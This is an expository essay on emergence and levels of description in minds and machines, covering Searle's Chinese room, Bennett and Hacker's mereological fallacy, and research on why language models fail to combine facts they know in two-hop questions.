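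### Does a false belief need more than weak emergence?

We can work out the frost warning's mistake without simulating anything, so it is not even weakly emergent. Reliability depends on organisation, but that alone does not make a particular error hard to predict. In a brain or a large neural network, we might have to simulate the whole system to discover what it will conclude, and the conclusion would then be weakly emergent. We would only need to know what the conclusion meant and compare it with the world to find out whether it was false.

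This comparison creates a technical problem because Bedau's definition covers only states that consist entirely of states of the system's parts. Whether it is freezing outside is not a state of anything in the householder's brain, so we could use a perfect simulation of her brain to predict that she would cover her plants, but not to find out that she was mistaken. For cases like this, Wimsatt suggests drawing the boundary of the system more widely. We could include the weather and, if biological function determines what a state means, the history that separates Davidson from Swampman. Once we have included enough, the falsehood of her belief follows from ordinary facts about the larger system.

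Those who think something more is needed can point out that calling a belief mistaken seems to imply that it ought to have been different. A complete description of neurons, weather and history covers what happened, and it is unclear how any "ought" could follow from that. Defenders of function-based theories reply that a false belief is defective just as a heart that does not pump is defective. Critics answer that natural selection explains why hearts exist without setting a standard that any heart ought to meet.

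Another argument is that false beliefs require strong emergence because believing anything requires consciousness, as Overgaard and Salice maintain, and consciousness is strongly emergent, as Chalmers maintains. Both premises are controversial, and they apply equally to true beliefs. A householder who believes there is frost is conscious whether she is right or wrong. So even if the premises are true, they give us a reason to think that believing requires more than weak emergence, but no reason to think that being wrong adds a further requirement.

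### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers on language models have used "emergence" in another sense. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion adjustable weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

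In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that some of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is. If errors are independent, steady improvement on each token produces a much more sudden improvement in the score:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
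|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that is right about each token half the time would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions and look no better than a model that knew nothing. A score that gave credit for each correct token would have shown its progress all along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several apparently sudden abilities improved smoothly when they used such scores.

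This correction was important, but it did not settle the matter. People who need to add two numbers want the whole answer to be right, so a jump in accuracy from 35 to 90 per cent matters to them even if accuracy per token improved gradually. The smooth curve helps with prediction only if someone measures it and knows how accuracy on each token affects accuracy on the whole answer. According to Krakauer and colleagues, other researchers have also questioned whether every sudden ability becomes gradual when the scoring changes. Another explanation is that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt, and that training them to follow instructions improves their performance further. If so, what looks like several new abilities may be a single, more general improvement.

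Krakauer and colleagues think both sides of the dispute were wrong to focus on whether abilities appear suddenly. They say that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with abilities that appear abruptly as models or their training data grow. In other sciences, emergence requires a simpler description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking any molecules, and this doesn't require a sudden change. A computer program may suddenly become useful when someone writes its last line, but that isn't emergence.

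For a language model, therefore, they require evidence that the network has developed such a simplified structure internally and uses it to produce the behaviour. They list five signs, at least some of which should be present: the system reorganises as it grows, changes rapidly in a way that resembles water freezing, uses compressed representations of its data, discovers new basic elements from which to build those representations, or applies what it learned on one task to different tasks. Test scores alone cannot provide this evidence, partly because training adjusts every component of a language model using enormous amounts of human text. A model could succeed by absorbing many specific patterns from that text without developing any simpler internal description.

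One of Krakauer and colleagues' best candidates for emergence in a language model is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to develop an internal representation of the board, which would be a compact way to keep track of which moves are legal. However, a later study described the network's internal model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also thought there was only weak evidence that the network used its representation to choose moves. They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete.

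This dispute is partly about a word. Wei and colleagues defined their term clearly, and it is useful to know whether the next model's abilities will surprise its developers. But surprise depends on what the developers measured and expected, whereas Krakauer and colleagues ask how the network works. A sudden jump in a model's score is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass their test.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas that are easy to adapt. A calculator beats people at arithmetic without being intelligent in this sense, while a mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but can see that two unrelated problems have the same structure. They consider such intelligence unproven in language models. Higher scores alone would not change their view, because their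 standard concerns whether a system relies on a few compact ideas as well as how many problems it can solve.

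## Mistakes made by mixing levels of description

Krakauer and colleagues want to know how a network works inside before calling its abilities emergent. But it is easy to misapply facts about a system's parts to the whole, and vice versa. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter describes a diner who can't decide between a cheeseburger and a pineapple burger. It does not follow that any of his neurons is having trouble deciding whether to fire. His indecision depends on thousands of neurons firing promptly and in an organised way.

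Level-mixing means applying a predicate or verdict to one level of description when we have grounds for it only at another. It can go upwards, as when someone learns that every neuron in a diner's brain is firing promptly and concludes that he has made up his mind, or downwards, as when someone sees him hesitate and looks for hesitant neurons. Hofstadter warned against the upward mistake with his drawing of the rational brain. He illustrated the downward one with a shared computer that became hopelessly slow once about 35 people were using it. He joked to its programmers that they should find where the system stored the number 35 and change it to 60. The number wasn't stored anywhere, because the limit came from how the whole system behaved under load. Similarly, a sprinter who runs 100 yards in 9.3 seconds doesn't have that number stored in his body.

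### What counts as a level

Writers on the mind use "level" in several senses, and an argument can go wrong by switching from one to another halfway through.

Philosophers often describe mistakes about levels in terms from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), although the book is about categories. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. He takes the university for one more building, when it is the way everything he has seen fits together. Ryle called this a category mistake, which means treating something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. He thought Descartes made this mistake by treating the mind as an extra thing inside the body. Category mistakes often produce odd lists, such as "a left glove, a right glove and a pair of gloves".

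Mixing levels of description doesn't always produce nonsense; sometimes the result is meaningful but false. "That neuron can't choose between the burgers" is probably a category mistake, because it is unclear what it would mean for a neuron to want a burger. But "the diner has made up his mind" makes sense and is just false.

Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969) distinguishes two ways of explaining what people do. A personal explanation is about the whole person. For example, a diner hesitates over two burgers because he likes cheeseburgers but the waiter has recommended the other one. A subpersonal explanation divides the diner into subsystems that each do part of the task. Perhaps one estimates how good each burger would be, another compares the estimates, and a third starts him speaking once the difference is large enough, so he hesitates while it is still too small. Drayson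 stresses in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that Dennett regarded both kinds of explanation as psychological. Critics had objected that if intelligent subsystems explain an intelligent person, those subsystems need the same kind of explanation, and so on forever. Dennett answered that the regress ends if each subsystem is simpler than the one it helps to explain, until the simplest can be described without psychological terms.

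Philosophers have since used the distinction in different ways. Drayson describes a group influenced by Wilfrid Sellars who think that personal explanations show why an action was reasonable, while subpersonal ones only describe causes. Jennifer Hornsby, a member of this group, denies that the distinction is simply between a whole and its parts. In *Personal and sub-personal*, she defends Dennett's early position and notes that he later stopped treating the personal level as truly independent. Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, proposes applying the distinction first to descriptions, and to explanations only through those descriptions. Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, questions the nearly universal assumption that we need the distinction to understand the mind.

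The neuroscientist David Marr used "level" for different questions about a single system. In *Vision* (1982) he explained his three levels with a cash register:

| Level | Question | Answer for a cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | What does it compute, and why? | It adds prices, because addition fits our rules for shopping |
| Representation and algorithm | What symbols and steps does it use? | It uses decimal digits, adds from the right and carries |
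| Implementation | What physical things carry out the steps? | Toothed wheels, or electronic circuits |

The "why" in the first row matters as much as the "what". If we buy nothing, we should pay nothing. The bill should be the same whatever order the cashier scans our shopping in, and whether or not we pay for it in two piles. If we return an item, we should get back what we paid for it. Marr pointed out that addition is the operation that meets these conditions.

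Marr's levels help identify what kind of mistake a machine has made. If a cash register's wheel sticks and never carries, the register will add 17 and 15 and get 22, which is a fault of implementation. If a shop gives away every third item and a customer buys three that cost £3 each, a register that adds perfectly will charge £9 instead of £6. It computes the wrong thing for that shop, even though its wheels and method are fine.

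Dennett had already set out a similar scheme in the 1970s. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes its three "stances" towards a chess computer. We can predict the computer's next move from the laws of physics, from its program, or by asking what a sensible player would do. The third way requires no knowledge of the program, so if two robots both behave like a woman called Mary, but only one of them uses her methods, we can credit both with all her beliefs. Stich complains that Dennett relies too much on ideal rationality. This makes errors hard to explain, because anyone who takes the third stance starts by assuming that a system believes what it ought to.

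Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) defines levels by parts and wholes. One activity is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for the other. In his main example, a rat finds its way around, its hippocampus forms a map of the place, synapses there strengthen, and NMDA receptors, proteins that help synapses strengthen, become active. Each activity is a component of the one before. These levels exist only within a particular mechanism. We can't place a receptor in the rat's brain at a higher or lower level than a valve in its heart, even though the valve is larger, unless some mechanism includes both.

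The adding procedure in a cash register is "above" the wheels in Marr's sense, but the wheels are not parts of the procedure. Both are in the same machine, and someone who looked for the procedure among its larger parts would be like Ryle's visitor looking for the university. Confusing Marr's levels with Craver's can also lead to the more serious mistake of thinking that faults at the bottom level don't matter at the top. The top level is independent of the bottom one in the sense that it makes no difference to the customer whether the register adds with wheels or circuits, but the customer still can't ignore a stuck wheel. Hofstadter's argument about faultless neurons can lead to the same confusion.

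### Do brains believe anything?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused neuroscientists of routinely confusing levels of description. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) defines this "mereological fallacy" as ascribing to parts what we can intelligibly ascribe only to the whole. They argue that a person's brain doesn't think, know or believe things, though the person does, just as an aeroplane's engines don't fly and the pulley inside a clock doesn't keep time. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of the claims they object to, such as J. Z. Young's claim that the brain holds encoded knowledge as books and computers do.

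Their argument has three steps:

1. It makes sense to say that something believes, sees or decides only if it makes sense to describe it as behaving in ways that show this.
2. Brains and their parts cannot behave in these ways. A child who thinks the cat is under the sofa can toddle over and look, but her prefrontal cortex cannot.
3. Therefore "her brain believes the cat is under the sofa" makes no sense. Since it makes no sense, it can't be true and can't explain anything.

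Bennett and Hacker accept that an animal can be in pain without showing it, so they do not mean that a belief is just behaviour. They also accept that some psychological words can apply to parts, since a leg can hurt. They object to saying that computers remember and calculate, but they do not count this as a mereological fallacy, because a computer is not part of a thinker.

Dennett first responded to Bennett and Hacker that he had made their point himself in 1969, when he wrote that being in pain is not a property of the brain. They reply that he was contrasting the mental with the mechanical, whereas they are contrasting wholes with parts. Their distinction applies even to an entirely mechanical process like timekeeping, because the whole clock keeps time, not its individual parts.

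His main objection was that neuroscience has discovered parts of the brain doing things strikingly like guessing and deciding, so it is reasonable to stretch those words to cover them. He argued that a small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without fully grasping what a doctor is, and that part of a brain can similarly "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can say her father is a doctor and point to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, but no part of a brain can do either. They add that we do not know what follows from premises about "sort of" believing.

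Bennett and Hacker use split-brain patients to argue that describing half a brain as knowing something explains nothing. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw on the side of his vision that reaches the left half of the brain and a snow scene on the side that reaches the right. His right hand picked out a picture of a chicken and his left hand a shovel. He explained that a shovel is needed to clean out the chicken shed. Researchers commonly say that the left half, which controlled his speech, did not know what the right half had seen and made up a reason. Bennett and Hacker think the severed connection already accounts for as much as anyone has explained, and that talk of halves knowing things only hides how much is missing.

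We could report the result without the word "know" by saying that information about the snow reached the left hand but not the speech system. But if the original statement is so easy to translate, it presumably meant something. *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* does not forbid new technical terms, so the dispute is partly about whether neuroscientists keep their technical sense separate from the ordinary one. According to *The Nonsense View*, Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards, and neuroscientists who know of it do not accept it.

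The philosopher John Searle accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing the behaviour that entitles us to say someone is in pain with the pain itself. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, thinks this is unfair, because they treat behaviour only as a criterion for pain, and a criterion can mislead us in a particular case. Searle also pointed out that a brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person, so the supposed fallacy is a category mistake of Ryle's kind. Humphries agrees but thinks this does no harm to Bennett and Hacker's case. Bennett and Hacker insist that the brain is part of a human being, even if it sounds odd to call it part of a person. They compare this with London, which is part of the United Kingdom but was not itself a member of the European Union when the country was.

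Searle held that consciousness happens in the brain as digestion happens in the stomach, and that a person is an embodied brain. Bennett and Hacker reply that Hacker would then be seven inches tall and weigh three pounds. They add that when we ask where someone had an idea, the answer is "in the library" and never "in the prefrontal lobes".

*Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of the book that records this debate, expresses doubt that the debate changed anyone's mind. We can avoid mixing levels without settling it. Suppose some cells in the diner's brain fire faster when he looks at the cheeseburger, and a researcher says that they "prefer" it. This is harmless as shorthand for their firing rate, but it becomes a mistake if the researcher concludes that the diner prefers the cheeseburger without checking how those cells affect what the diner says and orders.

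### The Chinese room

Searle's most famous argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), also involves a dispute about levels of description. Searle argued against the view that a computer with the right program literally understands language. Programs of the time could answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no.

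Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and the rulebook specifies which shapes to pass out in response. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the shapes are meaningless to him. Since he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rulebook as a program, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

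According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one component of a system, much like a computer's processor. The system also includes the rulebook and the man's notes, and it may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. On this view, Searle mixes levels when he infers that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't.

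Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

The philosopher Jack Copeland noticed that this answer needs the further premise that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. The original inference ran from a part to the whole, but this one runs from the whole man to a system inside him, and it is no more secure. A man may be unable to tell two strains of flu apart even though his immune system, in its own way, can. Defenders of the systems reply can say that memorising the rules has put a second mind in the same head. The man will answer no if we ask him in English whether he understands the story about the hamburger, but the answer that comes out will be yes if we ask in Chinese.

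Searle found the systems reply absurd. He answered that the part of the man that speaks English knows the story is about a restaurant, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about whether that is all the Chinese part knows. The systems reply therefore shows that Searle's inference is invalid, but not that the system understands anything.

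Searle accepted that a whole can understand even if its parts do not. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) explains that he regarded mental states as large-scale properties of neurons, much as liquidity is a large-scale property of molecules. He treated the room differently because he thought neurons have causal powers that a program lacks. He argued that a program specifies only how to rearrange symbols by their shape, and that no amount of rearranging gives them meaning. Someone who thinks a system's symbols get their meaning from what they respond to or how the system uses them will reject that claim, and the example of the man with the rulebook will not persuade them otherwise.

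In an exchange with Searle in *The New York Review of Books*, Dennett complained that Searle had presented his argument basically unchanged for fifteen years without answering his critics in detail, although by Searle's own count they had published more than 100 attacks on it. Paul Churchland, reviewing Searle's later book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *London Review of Books*, remarked that champions of artificial intelligence had embarrassed themselves by disagreeing about where the argument goes wrong.

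### Is thinking the manipulation of symbols?

Hofstadter agreed with Searle that early work on artificial intelligence had misunderstood the mind, but for a different reason. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence* (1982), later reprinted as "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", he accepted that the brain's low-level activity is a kind of computation but denied that thoughts are the things it computes with.

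The title of Douglas Hofstadter's essay "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream" refers to George Boole, who tried in the 1850s to write the laws of thought as a kind of algebra. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system can be generally intelligent if and only if it is a suitable physical symbol system, which stores symbols and changes them according to rules. Simon also said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Hofstadter replied that everything interesting takes less time than that, because the interesting question is how one recognises her.

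He called these faster processes subcognition. People who are good at anagrams, for example, find that the letters seem to rearrange themselves. They don't consciously apply a rule to each letter, and often can't explain where a solution came from. On Hofstadter's account, a symbol in the brain is an active pattern of firing that sets off other patterns with no central program in charge, whereas a symbol in a conventional program is a passive token that the program moves. He compared the brain's patterns to teams of ants, in which each ant follows simple rules without knowing what the colony is doing. Nenu explains that Hofstadter located thinking one level above these patterns and pictured thoughts as trips from symbol to symbol.

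Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes* includes a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which Hofstadter contrasts the rules at the bottom level with the thinking at the top. He says we can change the subject or style of our thoughts, but we cannot change how our neurons work by thinking. If he is right, it is a mistake to infer that thoughts follow strict rules because neurons do. Programmers who write rules for thoughts are trying to build the top level directly, without the lower-level activity that makes it flexible.

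*Hofstadter's quest* (Dennett, 1996) describes how flexible behaviour in Hofstadter's programs arises from many small processes that run side by side and depend partly on chance. One program, Copycat, solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" It has no fixed procedure for finding the answer. Some processes suggest groupings such as "kk", others strengthen or undo them, and the program can give different answers on different runs.

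The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the symbolic view, answered this kind of argument in a passage that Drayson quotes. He places states that may correspond to ordinary beliefs at the top of the system. Below them, he expects a great many operations on symbols that people's nervous systems carry out but people themselves never do. The symbolic view therefore allows for plenty of activity beneath the level of thought, but holds that this activity also consists of manipulating symbols.

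In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added an argument against networks without structured symbols. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts combine the same three symbols in different orders, but a network could have one thought without the other. If a network does produce both, they argued, it may just be implementing a symbol system, as wheels or circuits can implement addition.

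These views make different predictions. If subcognition only implements rules for thoughts, we should be able to predict what people will think from those rules alone, except when something breaks down. If Hofstadter is right, such rules will have many exceptions even in a healthy brain, and we will need subcognition to explain slips of the tongue, sudden insights and far-fetched analogies. The success of language models favours Hofstadter's view of how to build a flexible system, since nobody wrote rules for their thoughts, but it does not refute Fodor, because a network may develop structured symbols during training.

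### When we can infer across levels

Some inferences from one level to another are legitimate, and doctors and engineers could hardly work without them. One kind is legitimate because we define a property of the whole by its parts and their arrangement. For example, physicists can calculate the temperature of helium gas from the average energy of its atoms, although no single atom has a temperature. If that average doubles, so does the absolute temperature.

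Chalmers, who regards consciousness as strongly emergent, argues in *Response to Searle* that almost everything else follows from the physical structure of the world. For example, the location of all the matter determines where all the pigs are.

For most abilities of people and animals, we have no such definition and have to rely on experiments. Craver proposed a standard called mutual manipulability. An activity of a part is a component in the mechanism for an activity of the whole if:

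1. the part belongs to the whole;
2. we can change what the whole does by intervening on what the part does;
3. we can change what the part does by intervening on what the whole does.

The last two conditions rule out different things. If we unplug an electronic cash register, it stops adding, but giving it different sums to do has no effect on the plug. If the register beeps at each new item, giving it more items produces more beeps, but silencing the beeps doesn't change the totals. The circuit that carries digits meets both conditions.

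Baumgartner, who raised a similar problem for the interventionist reply to Kim's argument, objects that we can't intervene on a whole without also intervening on some of its parts, so an experiment testing the third condition can't isolate the whole's effect on a part. In practice, researchers usually give the animal a task and record what happens inside it. These recordings can be good evidence that a part is involved, even if the whole is not a separate cause of what happens in the part.

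We can know that a part meets the standard without knowing what it does. The psychologist Richard Gregory remarked in 1961 that removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but that this does not make the resistor a howl suppressor. Similarly, if damage to a brain region stops someone from remembering, that region was not necessarily doing the remembering.

We can combine these points into three questions about any inference from one level to another:

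1. What would make the claim true at each level? If there is no answer for one of them, we have made a category mistake.
2. What connects the two levels, a definition or the results of interventions?
3. Does that connection hold in this case, and does it support the whole conclusion?

The inference "a drug has blocked the NMDA receptors in this rat's hippocampus, so the rat will have trouble learning where a hidden platform is" makes sense at both levels, because researchers can measure whether the receptors are blocked and time how long the rat takes to find the platform. Experiments also connect the two levels. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats to find a platform just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water. Rats that received such a drug learned its position poorly, although they could still learn to tell two visible platforms apart. Effects also run in the other direction,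 since moving a rat to a different place changes which cells in its hippocampus fire. However, in 1995 two teams found that rats with earlier practice at similar tasks could learn a new position despite the drug. The inference is therefore sound as a prediction about inexperienced rats, but it may fail for experienced ones.

The inference "every part of this rat's hippocampus is working properly, so the rat is right about where the platform is" doesn't hold, although both claims again make sense, at least if rats can be right about such things. The experiments connect the receptors only with how well a rat learns where the platform was during training, and the rat is right only if the platform is still there. When Morris and colleagues took the platform away after training to test what the rats had learned, the rats that had not received the drug kept searching the part of the pool where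 it used to be.

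## Language models that know each fact and fail to combine them

A language model can know every fact it needs to answer a question and still answer wrongly. For example, it may know that *Hamlet* takes place in Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place.

This is a two-hop question, which a model can answer by chaining two facts through a linking item that the question does not name, in this case Denmark. Ofir Press and colleagues reported in 2022 that OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, even when they answered both single questions correctly. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single questions right. If a model knows both facts in 80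 cases and answers the combined question correctly in 60 of them, the gap is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. The product rule for chains of uncertain steps does not explain the gap, because the gap is measured only on cases where the model got both single facts right.

### How large is the gap?

Models released up to 2025 still had a compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each. A model had to give the birth year of a book's author, the capital of the country a park is in, the Spanish for a word's opposite, or twice the sum of a number and 100.

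| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

Making a model larger helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink between the versions of Llama 3 with 70 and 405 billion weights. The models with the smallest gaps, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. On a wider set of 18 tasks, when a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights could do the steps separately, it still failed to combine them in 20 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The prompts gave ten examples of inputs and outputs without explaining them, so a model also had to work out what the task was.

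Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-fact chains in ordinary language and tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. When asked about either fact alone, each model answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions correctly, but it answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. When the models got a combined question wrong, they usually gave the linking item instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital. Rewording the combined questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14 and lowered another's from 12 to 11.

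A model that gets a fact right once may get it wrong when the question is worded differently, so some apparent failures to combine facts could come from unreliable knowledge of the facts themselves. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a failure only if the model gave each fact correctly across several wordings, answered each part of the question correctly on its own, and still got the whole question wrong. The check on wording removed 15 to 44 per cent of the cases that passed the check on separate parts, but it lowered the overall failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge explains some of the failures but not most of them.

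Yu and colleagues asked models about dates, such as whether the telephone came before powered flight. These questions have no linking item, but they still require a model to combine facts. Three fairly small models had almost equally stable knowledge, at 88 to 90 per cent, yet differed widely on questions that needed two facts. Qwen3 failed none of the 17 questions for which it passed the checks, Qwen2.5 failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. These samples are small. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures on questions of all lengths and found that 28 per cent were problems of scoring or format.

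A model can also fail to combine facts it has been given. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents and a question that required both. They translated the documents into several languages and dropped any question that a model could answer without having both documents. With questions in English, Gemma-3-27B scored 56.1 out of 100 when both documents were in English and 50.8 when at least one was in another language.

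Meng and colleagues also asked about each step separately. Among the cases where Gemma's final answer was wrong, it had answered both steps correctly in 5 to 11 per cent when the documents were not all in the language of the question, and in 3 to 18 per cent when everything was in one language. These are shares of wrong answers, so we can't compare them directly with the compositionality gap. More surprisingly, Gemma had failed the first step in up to 33 per cent of the cases where its final answer was correct.

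### Right answers without any combining

Models answer some two-hop questions correctly without combining facts. When asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model may answer "Paris" only because many texts mention the tower and the city together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in a model's training text.

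Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for such direct routes inside Llama 3 by converting the activations of its middle layers into the words they most favoured. When the model went from a word to the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite showed up on the way. When it went from a film to the year its director was born, they could not detect the director, even though the answer was right. Whether the linking item showed up was only weakly related to how accurate the model was on a task. (The method can miss information that a network stores in some other form, so a linking item that does not show up may still be there.)

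Researchers can rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing." They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on all the individual facts. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on a question that required both facts, along with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on the same kind of question for the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

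That result depended on how the facts were presented to the model. Llama 3 answered some combined questions directly if both facts had always appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. It also answered some correctly when only the first fact was invented. In one example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the claim that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. The model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. That is clearly better than chance, but only about a third of the score it would have reached by combining every pair of facts it recalled.

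In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch so that they could control all of the training data. The data were biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions such as when someone's friend was born.

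The researchers then tried nine kinds of extra training text about some of the people. Most kinds combined facts, and the best of the nine raised accuracy on two-hop questions about those people to 76 per cent. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent with every kind of text. Accuracy on three-hop questions remained very low for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught the models associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

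### Two lookups in a single pass

When a model answers at once, it has to find the linking item and use it while the question passes through the layers. The usual account of how this works, applied to the question about *Hamlet*, has four steps:

1. The earlier layers process the phrase "the country where *Hamlet* takes place". They revise the list of numbers at the end of the phrase until it represents Denmark.
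2. Middle layers carry that information to the place where the model is preparing its answer, and combine it with the request for a capital.
3. Later layers use "Denmark" and "capital" to look up Copenhagen.
4. The last layer gives a high probability to "Copenhagen" as the next word.

The second lookup can fail even when the model has stored both facts. One explanation is that the layers run in a fixed order, so if the model works out Denmark only in layer 20, it cannot use a fact about Denmark stored in layer 10. There is some evidence for this. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports that in 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66 per cent of failed answers by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to use them.

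But timing cannot be the only problem. If a model stored facts evenly across its layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so the models that learned about Russ and Hay should have answered about half of the combined questions. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model's direct answers hardly improved.

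They suspected instead that the linking item was in the wrong form. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to take "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The activations that make the model output a name may not work for looking up a fact about the person.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar idea by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Shi trained changed facts into three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, for instance that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models gave the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of the questions that used one as a first step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. Before the change, they answered 51 to 54 per cent of the corresponding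 questions correctly. In one model, the activations for the phrase that stood for the linking item, such as "that person's country", still resembled the old item more than the new one in 62 per cent of the questions.

Shi then replaced those activations with the ones the original model produces when it reads the new item's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions had been between 21 and 28 per cent. It rose to about 55 per cent in one model and to between 35 and 51 per cent in the other two. Inserting activations for the old item or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. In a separate test on the unaltered models, inserting the right item helped in early or middle layers but not in late ones, which suggests that by then it was too late for the second lookup.

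Shi concludes that the models' reasoning is intact and that training stores new facts in the wrong form. The patching results support the second claim better than the first. The original models knew 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts, so if the second lookup had worked perfectly, supplying the right linking item should have produced more correct answers than it did.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trace the failure to the second lookup itself. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented symbols. It learned every fact individually, but its training combined only some of them. After long training, it could answer a new combination if the second fact had been part of a combination in training, even if the first had not. It consistently failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

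The first lookup worked, producing a representation of the linking item by layer 5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that representation with one of the same item from an unrelated fact, the network gave the right answer more and more often as training went on. It had therefore learned to represent the item in much the same way wherever it appeared.

They explain the failure by what the upper layers learn from a single fact. When a network learns that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, its input is the word "Denmark", and its lower layers find Copenhagen. The upper layers only pass the answer on, so they aren't trained to find Copenhagen from an internal representation of Denmark, which the two-hop question requires. Consistent with this, one fixed linear formula could convert the activations in layer 5 into those of the last layer almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well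 for two-hop questions. Further training that gave the upper layers the missing facts as activations instead of words made the network substantially better at the combinations it had failed.

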